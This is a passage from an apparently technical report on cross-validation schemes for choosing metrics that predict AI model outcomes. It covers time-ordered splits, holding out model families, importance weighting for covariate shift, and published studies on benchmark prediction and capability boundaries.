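Greater distance leaves less data for fitting, though. Any scheme that uses later data must have a δ of at most (1 − α)T, so with twelve models and an α of 0.75, at least one fold fits on a model no more than three places after one of its test models. In Li's simulation, removing 20 days on each side of a block removes only 40 of 2,400 fitting days, but in the twelve-model example, purging and the embargo remove up to three of nine fitting models.

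### When ordinary k-fold is still valid

Despite these problems, shuffled k-fold can work for some time series. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that it is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. An autoregressive model predicts each value of a series from the previous ones:

yₜ = φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

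Neighbouring values of y depend on one another, but the inputs already contain the past values that matter. If the errors ε are uncorrelated, knowing that the rule's prediction was too low on Monday doesn't help predict its error on Tuesday, so shuffled folds leak little information. This happens when the candidate model is flexible enough to include a better model as a special case. Bergmeir and colleagues note that this is common with machine learning methods, and in their tests k-fold cross-validation did better than holding out the end of the series.

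The condition fails when the model is too simple. If today's value depends on the last two days and the model uses only one, its errors will be correlated. In that case, *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) recommends leaving out one case at a time with a gap on both sides. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) suggests using the Ljung-Box test to look for correlation between errors at different lags, and warns that k-fold underestimates the true error of models that fail the test.

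Uncorrelated errors are also not quite enough, according to Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*. Lusompa considers leave-one-out cross-validation, for which the expected squared error is approximately

noise variance + the model's own squared error − 2 × Cov(prediction, ε),

where the covariance is between the prediction for a held-out case and that case's random error, averaged over cases. For independent data the covariance is zero, so the model with the smallest squared error of its own also has the smallest expected cross-validation error. In an autoregression, the random error in today's value carries over into tomorrow's inputs. Tomorrow is in the fitting set, so today's error affects the fitted coefficients and, through them, the prediction for today. The size of this effect can differ between candidate models, which can change their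 order.

Lusompa's argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. The bias disappears as the series grows, so it matters most for short series, for which Lusompa suggests using blocks.

An evaluator's rule usually predicts a model's target from that model's own score, without using the targets of earlier models. Because this isn't an autoregression, Bergmeir and colleagues' proof doesn't apply directly, but the same check on the errors still makes sense. If most models released in one year have better targets than the rule predicts, and most released in the next have worse ones, shuffled folds will leak. But with twelve models, the correlation between successive errors has a standard error of about 0.29, so it would have to reach nearly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance.

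### Comparisons on real and simulated series

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared eleven schemes for estimating prediction error on 62 real series, half of them stationary according to a statistical test. Each scheme estimated the error from the first 70% of a series, and this estimate was compared with the actual error on the rest. Shuffled k-fold had the best average rank on the stationary series. On the non-stationary series it was among the worst, and last-block holdout and repeated holdout gave the most accurate estimates. Across all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the forward schemes tended to overestimate it.

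Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetic (2020) later published a larger version under the same title, with 174 real series. They recommend contiguous folds for stationary series and still favour repeated holdout for non-stationary ones.

Real series differ in many ways at once. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, therefore simulated series of 10,000 observations and controlled how each one changed over time. The table gives the mean squared difference between estimated and actual error, multiplied by 100, for a linear regression:

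| Series | Shuffled ten-fold | Contiguous ten-fold | Contiguous with a gap | Expanding walk-forward | Last 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.088 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.428 |
| Average level drifts at random | 2.302 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.933 | 1.644 |

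Cross-validation was slightly better when nothing changed or when the coefficients moved in cycles, because future conditions then resemble past ones. Forward schemes were clearly better when the coefficients shrank steadily, by about 10% over the series. Schnaubelt again found that shuffled folds did worst and forward schemes did best on share prices from 1990 to 2015, and the difference was around 10% of the estimated error.

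Walk-forward validation still made predictions look more accurate than they were. When the coefficients shrank steadily, shuffled ten-fold cross-validation understated the unexplained share of the variance by 3.2 percentage points on average, and expanding walk-forward validation understated it by 1.8. Testing on only the last 10% of the data reduced this to 0.8 points, but the estimates varied more from one series to another.

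These studies measure how accurately a scheme estimates error, but an evaluator comparing metrics cares more about whether it picks the right candidate. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, used ten schemes to choose among 50 forecasting models on 3,111 series. The schemes found the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. The wrong picks usually lost little accuracy, because many candidates were about equally good. The typical loss was about 0.3% for most schemes, including shuffled k-fold, and 0.58% for a single holdout. On series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the losses were roughly 1.3% to 2.3%, and the single holdout was again the worst.

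The earliest folds of a walk-forward fit on very little data, but discarding them made the choice of model slightly worse across the full set of series that Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested. They suggest that discarding these folds helps on short series, but when they averaged errors across folds, the loss on those series was 1.39% with or without the early folds.

### An embargo does not fix a changing relation

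In Schnaubelt's simulations, adding a gap to contiguous folds made almost no difference, partly because the regression already included all the relevant past values and so left little dependence for a gap to remove. Even a gap that removed all the dependence would not have helped with the shrinking coefficients.

An embargo works by separating cases that carry information about one another. A relation can change over time even when the cases are independent, and D(δ) is then zero at every distance. The leakage bound correctly implies that later data contain no information about the particular test case, but they still contain information about the relation in the later period, which the evaluator would not have had at the time.

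For example, suppose there are four generations of three models each. Software maintainers merge 50% of the passing patches from the first generation, 45% from the second, 40% from the third and 35% from the fourth. The next generation, still unreleased, will be at 30%. The evaluator predicts each generation's share by averaging the shares of the fitting models:

| Generation tested | Actual share | Contiguous four-fold | Expanding walk-forward | Rolling, latest generation only |
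|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 40.0 | – | – |
| Second | 45 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Third | 40 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 45 |
| Fourth | 35 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 40 |
| Next | 30 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 35 |

Contiguous four-fold cross-validation has an average absolute error of 6.7 points, and its errors cancel out because half the predictions are too high and half are too low. The evaluator would conclude that the rule is imprecise but unbiased, yet its prediction for the next generation will be 12.5 points too high. Leaving a gap of one model on either side of each test block changes each four-fold prediction by at most one point.

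The average error from expanding walk-forward, 7.5 points, is also too small. But the errors are all in the same direction and grow from 5 to 7.5 to 10 points, which is a clear warning. The rolling version's predictions are consistently 5 points too high, including for the next generation.

This example has no noise and a very regular trend. If the relation had changed suddenly after the fourth generation, no split of the first four generations would have shown it. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (Otto, Fassò and Maranzano, 2024) makes the same point about non-stationary series, where the future may differ from both the fitting data and the test data.

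Guarding against change also uses up data, and with few models that can cost more than the change itself. Schnaubelt derives an approximation for the share of variance that a simple autoregression explains. Leaving out a small term, it is

R² ≈ φ_test² − (φ_test − φ_fit)² − (1 − φ_fit²)/n,

where φ_fit and φ_test are the true coefficients in the fitting and test periods and n is the number of fitting cases. Roughly the same formula holds for a metric that predicts a target, with φ as the correlation between them. If that correlation drifts from 0.6 to 0.5, the drift lowers R² by only 0.01, while fitting on six models instead of twelve lowers it by about 0.05. If the correlation drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the drift costs 0.25 and matters far more than the number of models. Walk-forward is therefore most useful against large changes, which are also the ones that would do the most damage to an evaluator's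 conclusions.

### Putting AI models in order

Release date is the natural time index for AI models because it determines which models an evaluator could have known about, but it is a poor measure of how closely two models are related. A developer may release a small model months after the large one it comes from, while two unrelated models may come out in the same week. Li notes that the leakage bound also applies to cases connected in a network, where distance is the number of links between them. A family tree of models is such a network, and holding out whole families is the natural counterpart to leaving a gap in time.

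To replay the past properly, an evaluator also has to recompute some scores at each dividing date, using only the models available then. For example, some composite indexes re-estimate every model's position whenever new models arrive, so the current value for a 2024 model partly reflects models from 2026. The same happens when someone fills gaps in a table of scores using all its rows. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measured a similar mistake in neural networks that forecast from short windows of past data. Building the windows before splitting the data, instead of afterwards, made the error under ten-fold cross-validation appear to fall by as much as 19%, from 2.09 to 1.68.

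Targets often arrive later than scores. Suppose a model comes out every two months, and it takes six months of use to find out how often it causes harm. When model 7 comes out, the evaluator has its benchmark scores but knows the targets only for models 1 to 4. A walk-forward that fits on models 1 to 6 would use two targets that nobody had yet measured. Leaving out those two models reduces the first fitting set from six models to four, and α from 0.50 to 0.33. This gap should match the real delay, including the time needed to collect and check the results.

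Models from the same period also tend to share methods, even when they come from different developers. If a new training method changes what a score means, a walk-forward that moves one model at a time soon has some of the affected models in its fitting set, so it predicts their contemporaries fairly well. This accuracy is little help to an evaluator who has no targets for any model in a new generation. Moving the dividing date by a whole generation comes closer to the evaluator's task.

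This leaves very few folds. Twelve models split evenly across four generations allow three folds, which fit on the first three, six and nine models. If targets take a full generation to resolve, only two folds remain. One fits on the first generation to predict the third, and the other fits on the first two generations to predict the fourth.

### What three or four folds can show

With so few folds, it is almost impossible to rank good metrics. If two metrics are equally good, one will beat the other in every fold a quarter of the time with three folds, and an eighth of the time with four. With 20 equally good candidates and three folds, two or three will typically finish in the top half every time by luck alone, and so look reliable across generations.

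Averaging across folds doesn't help much either. Suppose an evaluator subtracts metric A's error from metric B's in each fold. For the usual 95% interval to exclude zero, the average difference has to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences with three folds, 1.6 times with four, and 0.7 times with ten. These thresholds are too low for an expanding walk-forward, because its folds share fitting data.

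A short walk-forward is more useful for rejecting metrics than for choosing the best one, because large failures are easier to see. If a rule's predictions are within three points on two generations and then 15 points too high on the next, and the target measurements are accurate to a few points, the evaluator has good reason to distrust the rule. It also helps to report each fold's error separately and in order, including its direction, since an average would hide the pattern in the merge-rate example.

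Later folds in an expanding walk-forward test newer models and also fit on more data than earlier ones. A steady error across folds could therefore mean that the relation is stable, or that it is changing while the extra data compensate. A rolling window keeps the amount of data constant, so running both versions can help separate the two effects, although the answer will be rough with windows of three to six models.

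Li suggests using one scheme to choose metrics and another to check them. An evaluator could compare candidates with purged k-fold on the first three generations, since efficient use of data matters most at that stage, then test the chosen metrics once on the fourth. If the evaluator switches metrics because of a poor result, the new choice can't be cleanly tested until the next generation's targets are known.

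## Cross-validation for model families and shifted populations

Splitting by release date can still leave closely related models on both sides of the split. When it does, the test overstates how well a metric will work for a developer with no models in the record.

### What a sibling gives away

Suppose an evaluator has twenty models, five from each of four developers, and predicts maintainers' merge rates from pass rates. Each developer's models depart from the general relation by a shared amount, perhaps because they were trained on similar code. These shared amounts have a standard deviation of 4 points, and individual models depart by a further 2 points. The evaluator is choosing between two corrections to the prediction. The simple rule adds the average departure of all the models used for fitting. The matching rule uses the other scores of the model being predicted to find the developer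 whose models it most resembles, and adds that developer's average departure.

The typical errors, in points, are:

| Rule | Leaving out one model | Leaving out one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Matching | 2.2 | 6.1 |

When a model's four siblings stay in the fitting set, the matching rule uses them, which cancels the shared departure and leaves only individual differences, for an error of √(4 + 4/4) = 2.2. When all of a developer's models are held out, the rule applies an unrelated developer's departure, and the error rises to √(16 + 16 + 4 + 4/5) = 6.1. The matching rule is therefore the right choice for the next model from one of these four developers, but not for a model from a fifth. Ordinary random folds would also favour it, because with folds of four models and families of five, every test model has a sibling in the fitting set.

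The siblings also make the sample smaller than it looks. For n models in families of m, the effective number of models for estimating an average is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between siblings' departures. Here ρ is 16/20 = 0.8, so twenty models carry about as much information as 4.8 unrelated ones.

The same reversal happens with real data. *Refnd* (2026) describes two models that predict how well peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, kill microbes. With a random split, a linear model's predictions correlated at 0.60 with the measurements and a neural network's at 0.66. But 87% of the test peptides closely resembled ones in the fitting data. When the researchers kept similar peptides on the same side of the split, both correlations fell to about 0.51, and the linear model's was slightly higher.

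Leaving out whole groups can lower accuracy by removing leaks between related examples or by making the fitting data less varied. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) tested these two explanations on a benchmark where multiple cell images come from the same original picture. Accuracy rose when the training set included other cells from a test cell's picture, but not when it merely covered more pictures. A second benchmark showed a gap twelve times as large, but the experiment needed to separate the two explanations was not run there. The models still benefited from the leak after the researchers tried to erase traces of the original picture from the models' internal features, so checking for such traces is no substitute for a grouped split.

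AI models from the same family make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. These shared errors make it likely, though they don't prove, that models from the same family also deviate in similar ways from the relation between a metric and a target.

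However, company names are an imperfect guide to which models are related. On a second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. On that leaderboard, pairs agreed about 13 points more often when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points more often when they came from the same company. Leaving out one leading developer therefore removes the most obviously related models, but the remaining leading models may still be far from independent of those left out.

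### The rule from ecology

Ecologists met this problem early because nearby animals and places tend to be alike. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, list the main ways observations can depend on one another. They may be close in time or space, belong to the same group (such as a herd that moves together), or share evolutionary ancestry. Most of these have parallels among AI models, which may have close release dates, the same developer or the same base model.

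Roberts and colleagues propose block cross-validation, which holds out a whole time period, region, group or branch of the family tree at once. Across the cases they tested, they found it "nearly universally more appropriate" than random cross-validation for predicting new data and for choosing causal predictors. They recommend it wherever the data have such a structure, even if the fitted model's errors show no visible correlation. This is stricter than the advice for autoregressions, and it suits an evaluator whose dozen models are too few to reveal correlated errors.

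The held-out block has to match the intended use. *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations*, published in Ecography, includes a case study that blocks animal-tracking data both by individual and by group. The corresponding levels for AI are settings of one model, models in one family, and different families. Holding out one setting at a time tests a rule on a model whose other settings were used to fit it.

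*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applies the same reasoning to medicine. If researchers cut brain recordings from 30 people into 600 segments, they still have only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. Repeating a random split of the segments a hundred times makes the estimate steadier but no more relevant to a new patient. By the same logic, an evaluator who runs forty settings of eight models has at most eight independent cases.

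Roberts and colleagues also discuss blocking on the predictors, for instance by holding out the highest values, when the goal is to extrapolate. Kearns did much the same when he fitted on the weakest 80% of models and predicted the strongest 20%. Holding out the strongest models differs from holding out a family, because a stronger model may come from an old family, and a new family may be no stronger than the old ones.

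### Do commonsense benchmarks predict anything for a new family?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, by Ine Gevers and Walter Daelemans, applies family holdout to a question close to the evaluator's. It examines whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict performance on eight other language tasks, such as recognising that a character holds a false belief or noticing sarcasm. In a commonsense benchmark, a model might have to pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from six families: Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

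They fitted a ridge regression on five model families, predicted each model in the sixth, and repeated this with each family held out in turn. The baseline predictors were the logarithm of model size and the average score on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense. They then added the average commonsense score and measured how much the predictions improved. All rescaling used only the five families used for fitting.

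The measure was R², which is negative when predictions are worse than guessing the average. With commonsense scores included, the best R² for accuracy was 0.48 on the false-belief task and 0.45 on TRIP, a task about the physical plausibility of short stories. A task on presuppositions reached 0.24. The results for three other tasks depended on the scoring method, and R² was negative throughout for the last two, sarcasm and a test of social inference.

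On the false-belief task, R² improved by 0.77 over the baseline, which is more than the final R². The baseline's R² must therefore have been about −0.28, and more than a third of the improvement only brought the predictions up to the level of guessing the average. On TRIP, the baseline's R² was 0.04, so nearly all of the 0.41 improvement is useful prediction.

A second analysis gave a less favourable result. Gevers and Daelemans correlated each commonsense benchmark with each task after controlling for size, family and the unrelated benchmarks, and none of the correlations remained significant. Both results can be right, because controlling for family leaves only differences within families, whereas family holdout also measures how well the benchmarks predict a whole family's performance. The second analysis also had low statistical power, with only 23 models and several variables to control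 for.

Their family holdout is probably an easier test than a developer's next product would be. Pythia and OPT, which supply nine of the 23 models, date from 2022 and 2023 and are base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. The others are all instruction-tuned and date from 2024. When OPT is left out, Pythia still provides the regression with data on how older base models behave. Leaving out both at once would have been a harder test, closer to a change of generation, but it would have left only fourteen models for fitting.

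The benchmark rankings are a poor guide for choosing a model. Models' ranks on a commonsense benchmark and on a task scored by accuracy differed by 5.7 to 6.3 places on average, depending on the benchmark, while two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by about 7.7. Picking a benchmark whose subject matched the task didn't help, since matched pairs correlated less strongly overall than mismatched ones. Versions of the benchmarks with flawed questions removed or reworded did not systematically predict better than the originals.

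### A new family and a stronger model are different tests

Bowyer and colleagues, who used mRMR to choose questions that predict a model's score on a whole benchmark, also tested their method on unseen families. In each of five runs they kept one family (Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Llama or 01.AI) out of the 30 source models, chose 10% of the questions, and predicted the scores of the missing family. In a separate test they drew the source models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and predicted the strongest 30%. These are the typical errors, in points:

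| Models to predict | mRMR with kernel ridge | Average of random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the source models | 1.90 | 3.51 |
| From an unseen family | 1.92 | 3.34 |
| Stronger than the source models | 11.36 | 3.82 |

The last row covers seven benchmarks and the others six, but the rows are comparable because the method's error on similar models was nearly the same for both sets. Leaving out a model family hardly changed the average error, though its margin of error grew from 0.05 to 0.18. The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order rose only from 9.3% to 10.1%. With stronger models, that share was 24.5%, about twice the 12.1% for a plain average of scores on random questions.

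The good result for new families should not reassure someone choosing among separate benchmarks, because the questions here are part of the target and so are linked to it in any family. Bowyer and colleagues also identified families by their leaderboard names, so a descendant of a Llama model published under another name could have stayed among the source models.

A new developer can matter much more when the indicator and the target are different tests. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) used scores for 34 models from ten developers to predict results on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Amin left out one developer at a time, among those with at least three models, and the average error for the omitted developer was 6.5 points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic.

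The mean of these four errors is 9.2 points. Amin reports a correlation of 0.72 and a spread around the line that together imply a standard deviation of about 12 points for GPQA scores, so always guessing the overall average would miss by roughly nine points. The comparison is rough because the four developers are not the whole sample, but it suggests that a correlation of 0.72 across models can help very little in predicting scores for a developer whose models were not used to calculate it.

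Part of the reason is that developers improve different things at different rates. Across Google's models, a 10-point rise in the coding score went with an 11.5-point rise in the science score, compared with 2.3 points across DeepSeek's. Each slope is based on a handful of releases and mostly on developers' self-reported scores, so it may change considerably. Amin's wider theory, which treats the slopes as signs of something like phase transitions in physics, needs much more data.

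An evaluator who also uses the data to choose the metric has to do so without the held-out family, as in nested cross-validation. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a study of language models trained on their own output, applies this method to three families. For each held-out family, the procedure chose the best of 15 pairs of features by fitting on one of the two remaining families and testing on the other. It then used the chosen pair to classify the held-out family. The average AUC was 0.935, compared with 0.931 for one fixed pair. Although the data has 660 rows, three families are far too few to distinguish such similar results.

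### Relatives of the models that shaped the test

Family leakage can begin before anyone fits a rule, if a benchmark's builders use existing models to decide which questions to keep. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) built a test of whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. They kept sentences that had fooled at least two of five models, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. This deliberately makes the test harder for those five models, but it may also be unfair to other models in the same families if they share blind spots.

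To check, they built a "family-blind" set of sentences for each of the five families, keeping only those that had fooled at least two of the other four models. They rescored every model on each set and compared the family's average gain with the other models' average gain. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta's models gained 0.113 more than the others, DeepSeek's 0.069 more and xAI's 0.068 more. Google's gained 0.022 more, and OpenAI's gained 0.014 less. The best score on the full test is 0.36, so a difference of 0.07 or 0.11 could easily change a ranking.

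The effect extends beyond the five models themselves. Without them, Meta's figure was 0.116 and DeepSeek's 0.058, and the xAI model that helped choose the sentences isn't on the leaderboard at all. But Meta has only two models there, so the 0.116 describes a single model. The comparison also assumes that, without any family effect, all models would gain equally from an easier set, which isn't always true. On a separate set of ordinary errors, GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 higher than on the benchmark, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.58 higher.

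An evaluator who excludes Meta's models when fitting a rule has not fully held out the family if a Meta model helped shape one of the benchmarks. A developer whose models were not used to select that benchmark's questions will face an easier test than Meta did, so the same score may indicate less ability.

The grader may also come from the same family as the models it grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, weaker models received too much credit because they shared some of the grader's mistakes, and models from the grader's own company often gained the most. Burkert and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their translation test, where graders favoured their own company's models by 0.025 on a five-point scale. Their graders compared two English texts, a task in which shared gaps in knowledge matter less than in marking exam questions without an answer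 key.

### Reweighting the old models

Holding out families deals with dependence between models. When the next generation will contain familiar kinds of models in different proportions, which is covariate shift, the evaluator can instead give more weight to the old models that resemble the new ones. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed

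weighted error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ), with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

where f₋ᵢ is the rule fitted without model i, ℓ measures the size of the error, and w is the importance weight. If a kind of model is four times as common in the new population as in the old, each old example counts four times.

Take the earlier case of thirty models, 24 small and six large, and suppose that 80% of the next generation will be large. Small models fall from 80% to 20% of the total and get a weight of 0.25, while large ones rise from 20% to 80% and get a weight of 4. The evaluator is comparing two metrics:

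| Metric | Error on small models | Error on large models | Ordinary average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Ordinary cross-validation prefers A and the weighted version prefers B, which is indeed better for the new mix.

The method works only under pure covariate shift, for which Sugiyama and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is almost unbiased. The weights correct only for changes in how often each score occurs, so no weighting of the old models can make up for a concept shift, where the relationship between scores and outcomes changes.

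Weighting also costs precision. A common measure of what is left is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

With equal weights it equals the number of models. Now take ten models, nine weighted 0.5 and one weighted 5.5. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 9 × 0.25 + 30.25 = 32.5, so

n_eff = 100 / 32.5 = 3.1.

The ten models have an effective sample size of about three, and one of them has 55% of the weight. If its error had been 4 points instead of 12, the estimate would have been 4.4 points lower. In the example with thirty models, the effective sample size is 9.2. Both effective sizes assume that the models are unrelated, so they would be smaller if some of the heavily weighted models came from the same family.

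When the new models lie outside the old range, the weights are undefined because w(x) divides by P_old(x), which is zero there. If the best old model scored 30 on RoboDojo, for example, there is no old model with a score of 65 to give extra weight to.

Software may still produce an estimate when the old models don't cover the new range. Suppose ten old models have scores of 15, 20, 22, 25, 28, 32, 35, 38, 40 and 45, and the new ones cluster around 60. If an evaluator approximates each group by a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, every old model gets a positive weight, because a normal curve never reaches zero. But the model at 45 receives 70% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 1.9. The estimate therefore mostly reflects that one model's error, even though the new models score about 15 points higher. The raw weights average only 0.14, which is a warning sign,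 because correct weights average about 1 when the old models cover the new range.

### Choosing when the test population is unlike any in the record

Group holdout estimates the error on a new group with less bias than random folds, but it is not guaranteed to pick the best candidate. This problem arose in image recognition research on "domain generalization", in which a system learns from, say, photographs, paintings and cartoons and must then recognise objects in sketches. By 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods for this task but had tuned and compared them inconsistently.

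Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods on seven collections of images under the same conditions. With careful tuning, no method clearly beat ordinary training on the pooled images. They also compared three ways of choosing settings. One used held-out images from the training domains, another left out each training domain in turn, and the third used images from the test domain itself, which a real user can't do. Using the test domain worked best, as expected. More surprisingly, held-out images from the training domains generally led to better choices than leaving out a domain.

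This is likely because these collections have only a few domains each. With three training domains, leaving one out means tuning a system that learns from two, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. The estimates are also noisy, and Cawley and Talbot showed that noise can do more harm than bias when choosing among candidates. An evaluator who has models from four developers faces much the same problems.

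Later work helps explain when the simpler approach is good enough. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that accuracy on familiar data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data across many models and datasets, though not for every shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) showed that the relation can reverse, so that the model with the best score on familiar data is a poor choice for a new source. Nobody can tell from the familiar data alone whether the relation will hold or reverse.

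Bowyer and colleagues' results on stronger models fit this history. The methods that learned most from the source models did best when the model population stayed the same, but when it changed, the average score on randomly chosen questions beat nearly all of them. An evaluator who expects a large shift should therefore include a simple baseline among the candidates and require any more elaborate choice of metrics to beat it on held-out model families as well as on random folds.

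### Matching the split to the question

The stricter tests leave much less data for fitting. Suppose four developers have each released one model in each of three generations. Leaving out one developer leaves nine of the twelve models for fitting. Predicting the third generation from the first two leaves eight. Predicting one developer's third-generation model without using that developer's earlier models or any other third-generation model leaves six. It makes sense to choose a split that is as strict as the decision requires, but no stricter.

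| What will be new | Hold out | Fit on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model of a known family | One model, with all its settings | All other models, including siblings | Understates the error for other families |
| A new developer | All of one developer's models and their known descendants | Other developers' models | Only as many folds as developers |
| A different mix of familiar models | One model or family at a time, with importance weights | The remaining models | Fails if the relation changes or the new models lie outside the old range |
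| The next generation | The whole of a later generation | Earlier generations only | Usually two or three folds |
| A new developer in the next generation | One developer's models in a later generation | Other developers' earlier models | Very little fitting data |

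## How metrics chosen on older models do on newer ones

Testing on later generations gives an evaluator only two or three error figures per metric, and averaging them can hide the most important one. Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two metrics using four generations of three models each, all with known targets. Metric A equals the target but is capped at 35. Metric B is always 4 points off, too high for some models and too low for others.

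| Generation | Targets | Scores on A | Average error of A | Average error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 12, 14 | 10, 12, 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 20, 22, 24 | 20, 22, 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 30, 32, 34 | 30, 32, 34 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 40, 42, 44 | 35, 35, 35 | 7 | 4 |

Over all twelve models, the average error is 21/12 = 1.75 for A and 4 for B. A also correlates better with the target, at 0.97 compared with about 0.94 for B (if B's errors are unrelated to the target). In walk-forward validation, which here tests on each generation after the first, A has an average error of (0 + 0 + 7)/3 = 2.33, still well below 4. Anyone using any of these three summaries would choose A, although it gives the newest models identical scores and its error on them averages 7 points.

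A's average error hides the jump in its errors in the fourth generation (0, 0, 7). Within that generation the errors are 5, 7 and 9, so they grow with the target and will be larger for stronger models. If the next generation's targets are 50, 52 and 54, A will be off by 17 points and B still by 4. A's average error over all the models would then be 4.8, exceeding B's for the first time, but the evaluator would already have used A on the fifth generation.

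A large error in one generation isn't always a reason to drop a metric, since with only three models it can happen by chance. Here the cause is visible, because three different models all have the maximum score. Before the fourth generation, the errors show no sign of the problem, and the only clue is that the best score, 34, is close to the maximum.

Tests on real models rarely have targets this clean. Most check whether a relation among benchmark scores, or between scores and something like training compute, still holds for later models.

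### Capability boundaries from one period to the next

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies how high a model can score on a benchmark given the compute used for its initial training (pre-training). Compute is the indicator and the benchmark score is the target. The main data came from a public leaderboard of open models, many of which are further-trained versions of a few popular base models.

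For each benchmark they fitted a capability boundary, a curve meant to have 98% of models at or below it at every level of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the logarithm of compute, and the curve rises from y₀ towards a plateau at y₀ + L. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up to the 98th percentile. The fit doesn't use the best score at each level of compute because one unusual model can set it. For example, one version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%.

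They divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering the three quarters up to March 2025, then fitted the curves on each period and tested them on the next. On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning), the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models exceeded the curve on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, especially in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

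An error of 2 points is large because the curve should leave only 2% of models above it. An error of −2 means that 4% exceeded it, twice the intended share. An error of +2 means that none did, which would also happen if the curve were far too high, so coverage alone can't show that a curve is accurate. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also measured the loss used in fitting, which grows when a curve is too high, and found that it was steady on the same four benchmarks.

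The test periods also closely resembled the fitting periods. The researchers predicted only about three months ahead, and many new models shared a base model with old ones. The leaderboard had 156 versions of Llama 3 8B in the third period and 197 in the fourth. The researchers also tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered. This restriction keeps a failure to extrapolate from being mistaken for a change in the relation, but it excludes any model trained with more compute than its predecessors, which is often what people most want to predict.

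A longer check used about 2,400 other open models from April 2024 to March 2026, some built on newer base models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old curves mostly remained above the best new scores, again with exceptions in mathematics. This is good evidence against a sudden general jump in scores at a given level of compute, though a curve that was too high to begin with would also have stayed above them.

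In a separate analysis based on model size and release date, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the whole period. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, which seems to conflict with the stable boundary above. A likely explanation is that developers now train small models on much more data, which takes more compute for a model of the same size. Compute could then remain a fairly stable indicator of the best MMLU-Pro scores while size did not.

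Four stable benchmarks out of six is also not a general success rate, because several boundaries rose sharply between the first two periods on an older version of the leaderboard with different tests. By the third period, extra compute brought little or no gain on any of those tests except MMLU.

The study also contains a small example of a choice that looks best on old data and does worse on new data. The researchers compared four shapes for the boundary, with these average coverage errors in percentage points:

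| Shape of the boundary | Period used for fitting | Next period |
|---|---|---|
| One level for all models | 4.12 | 3.60 |
| A separate level for each range of compute | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.83 | 2.41 |
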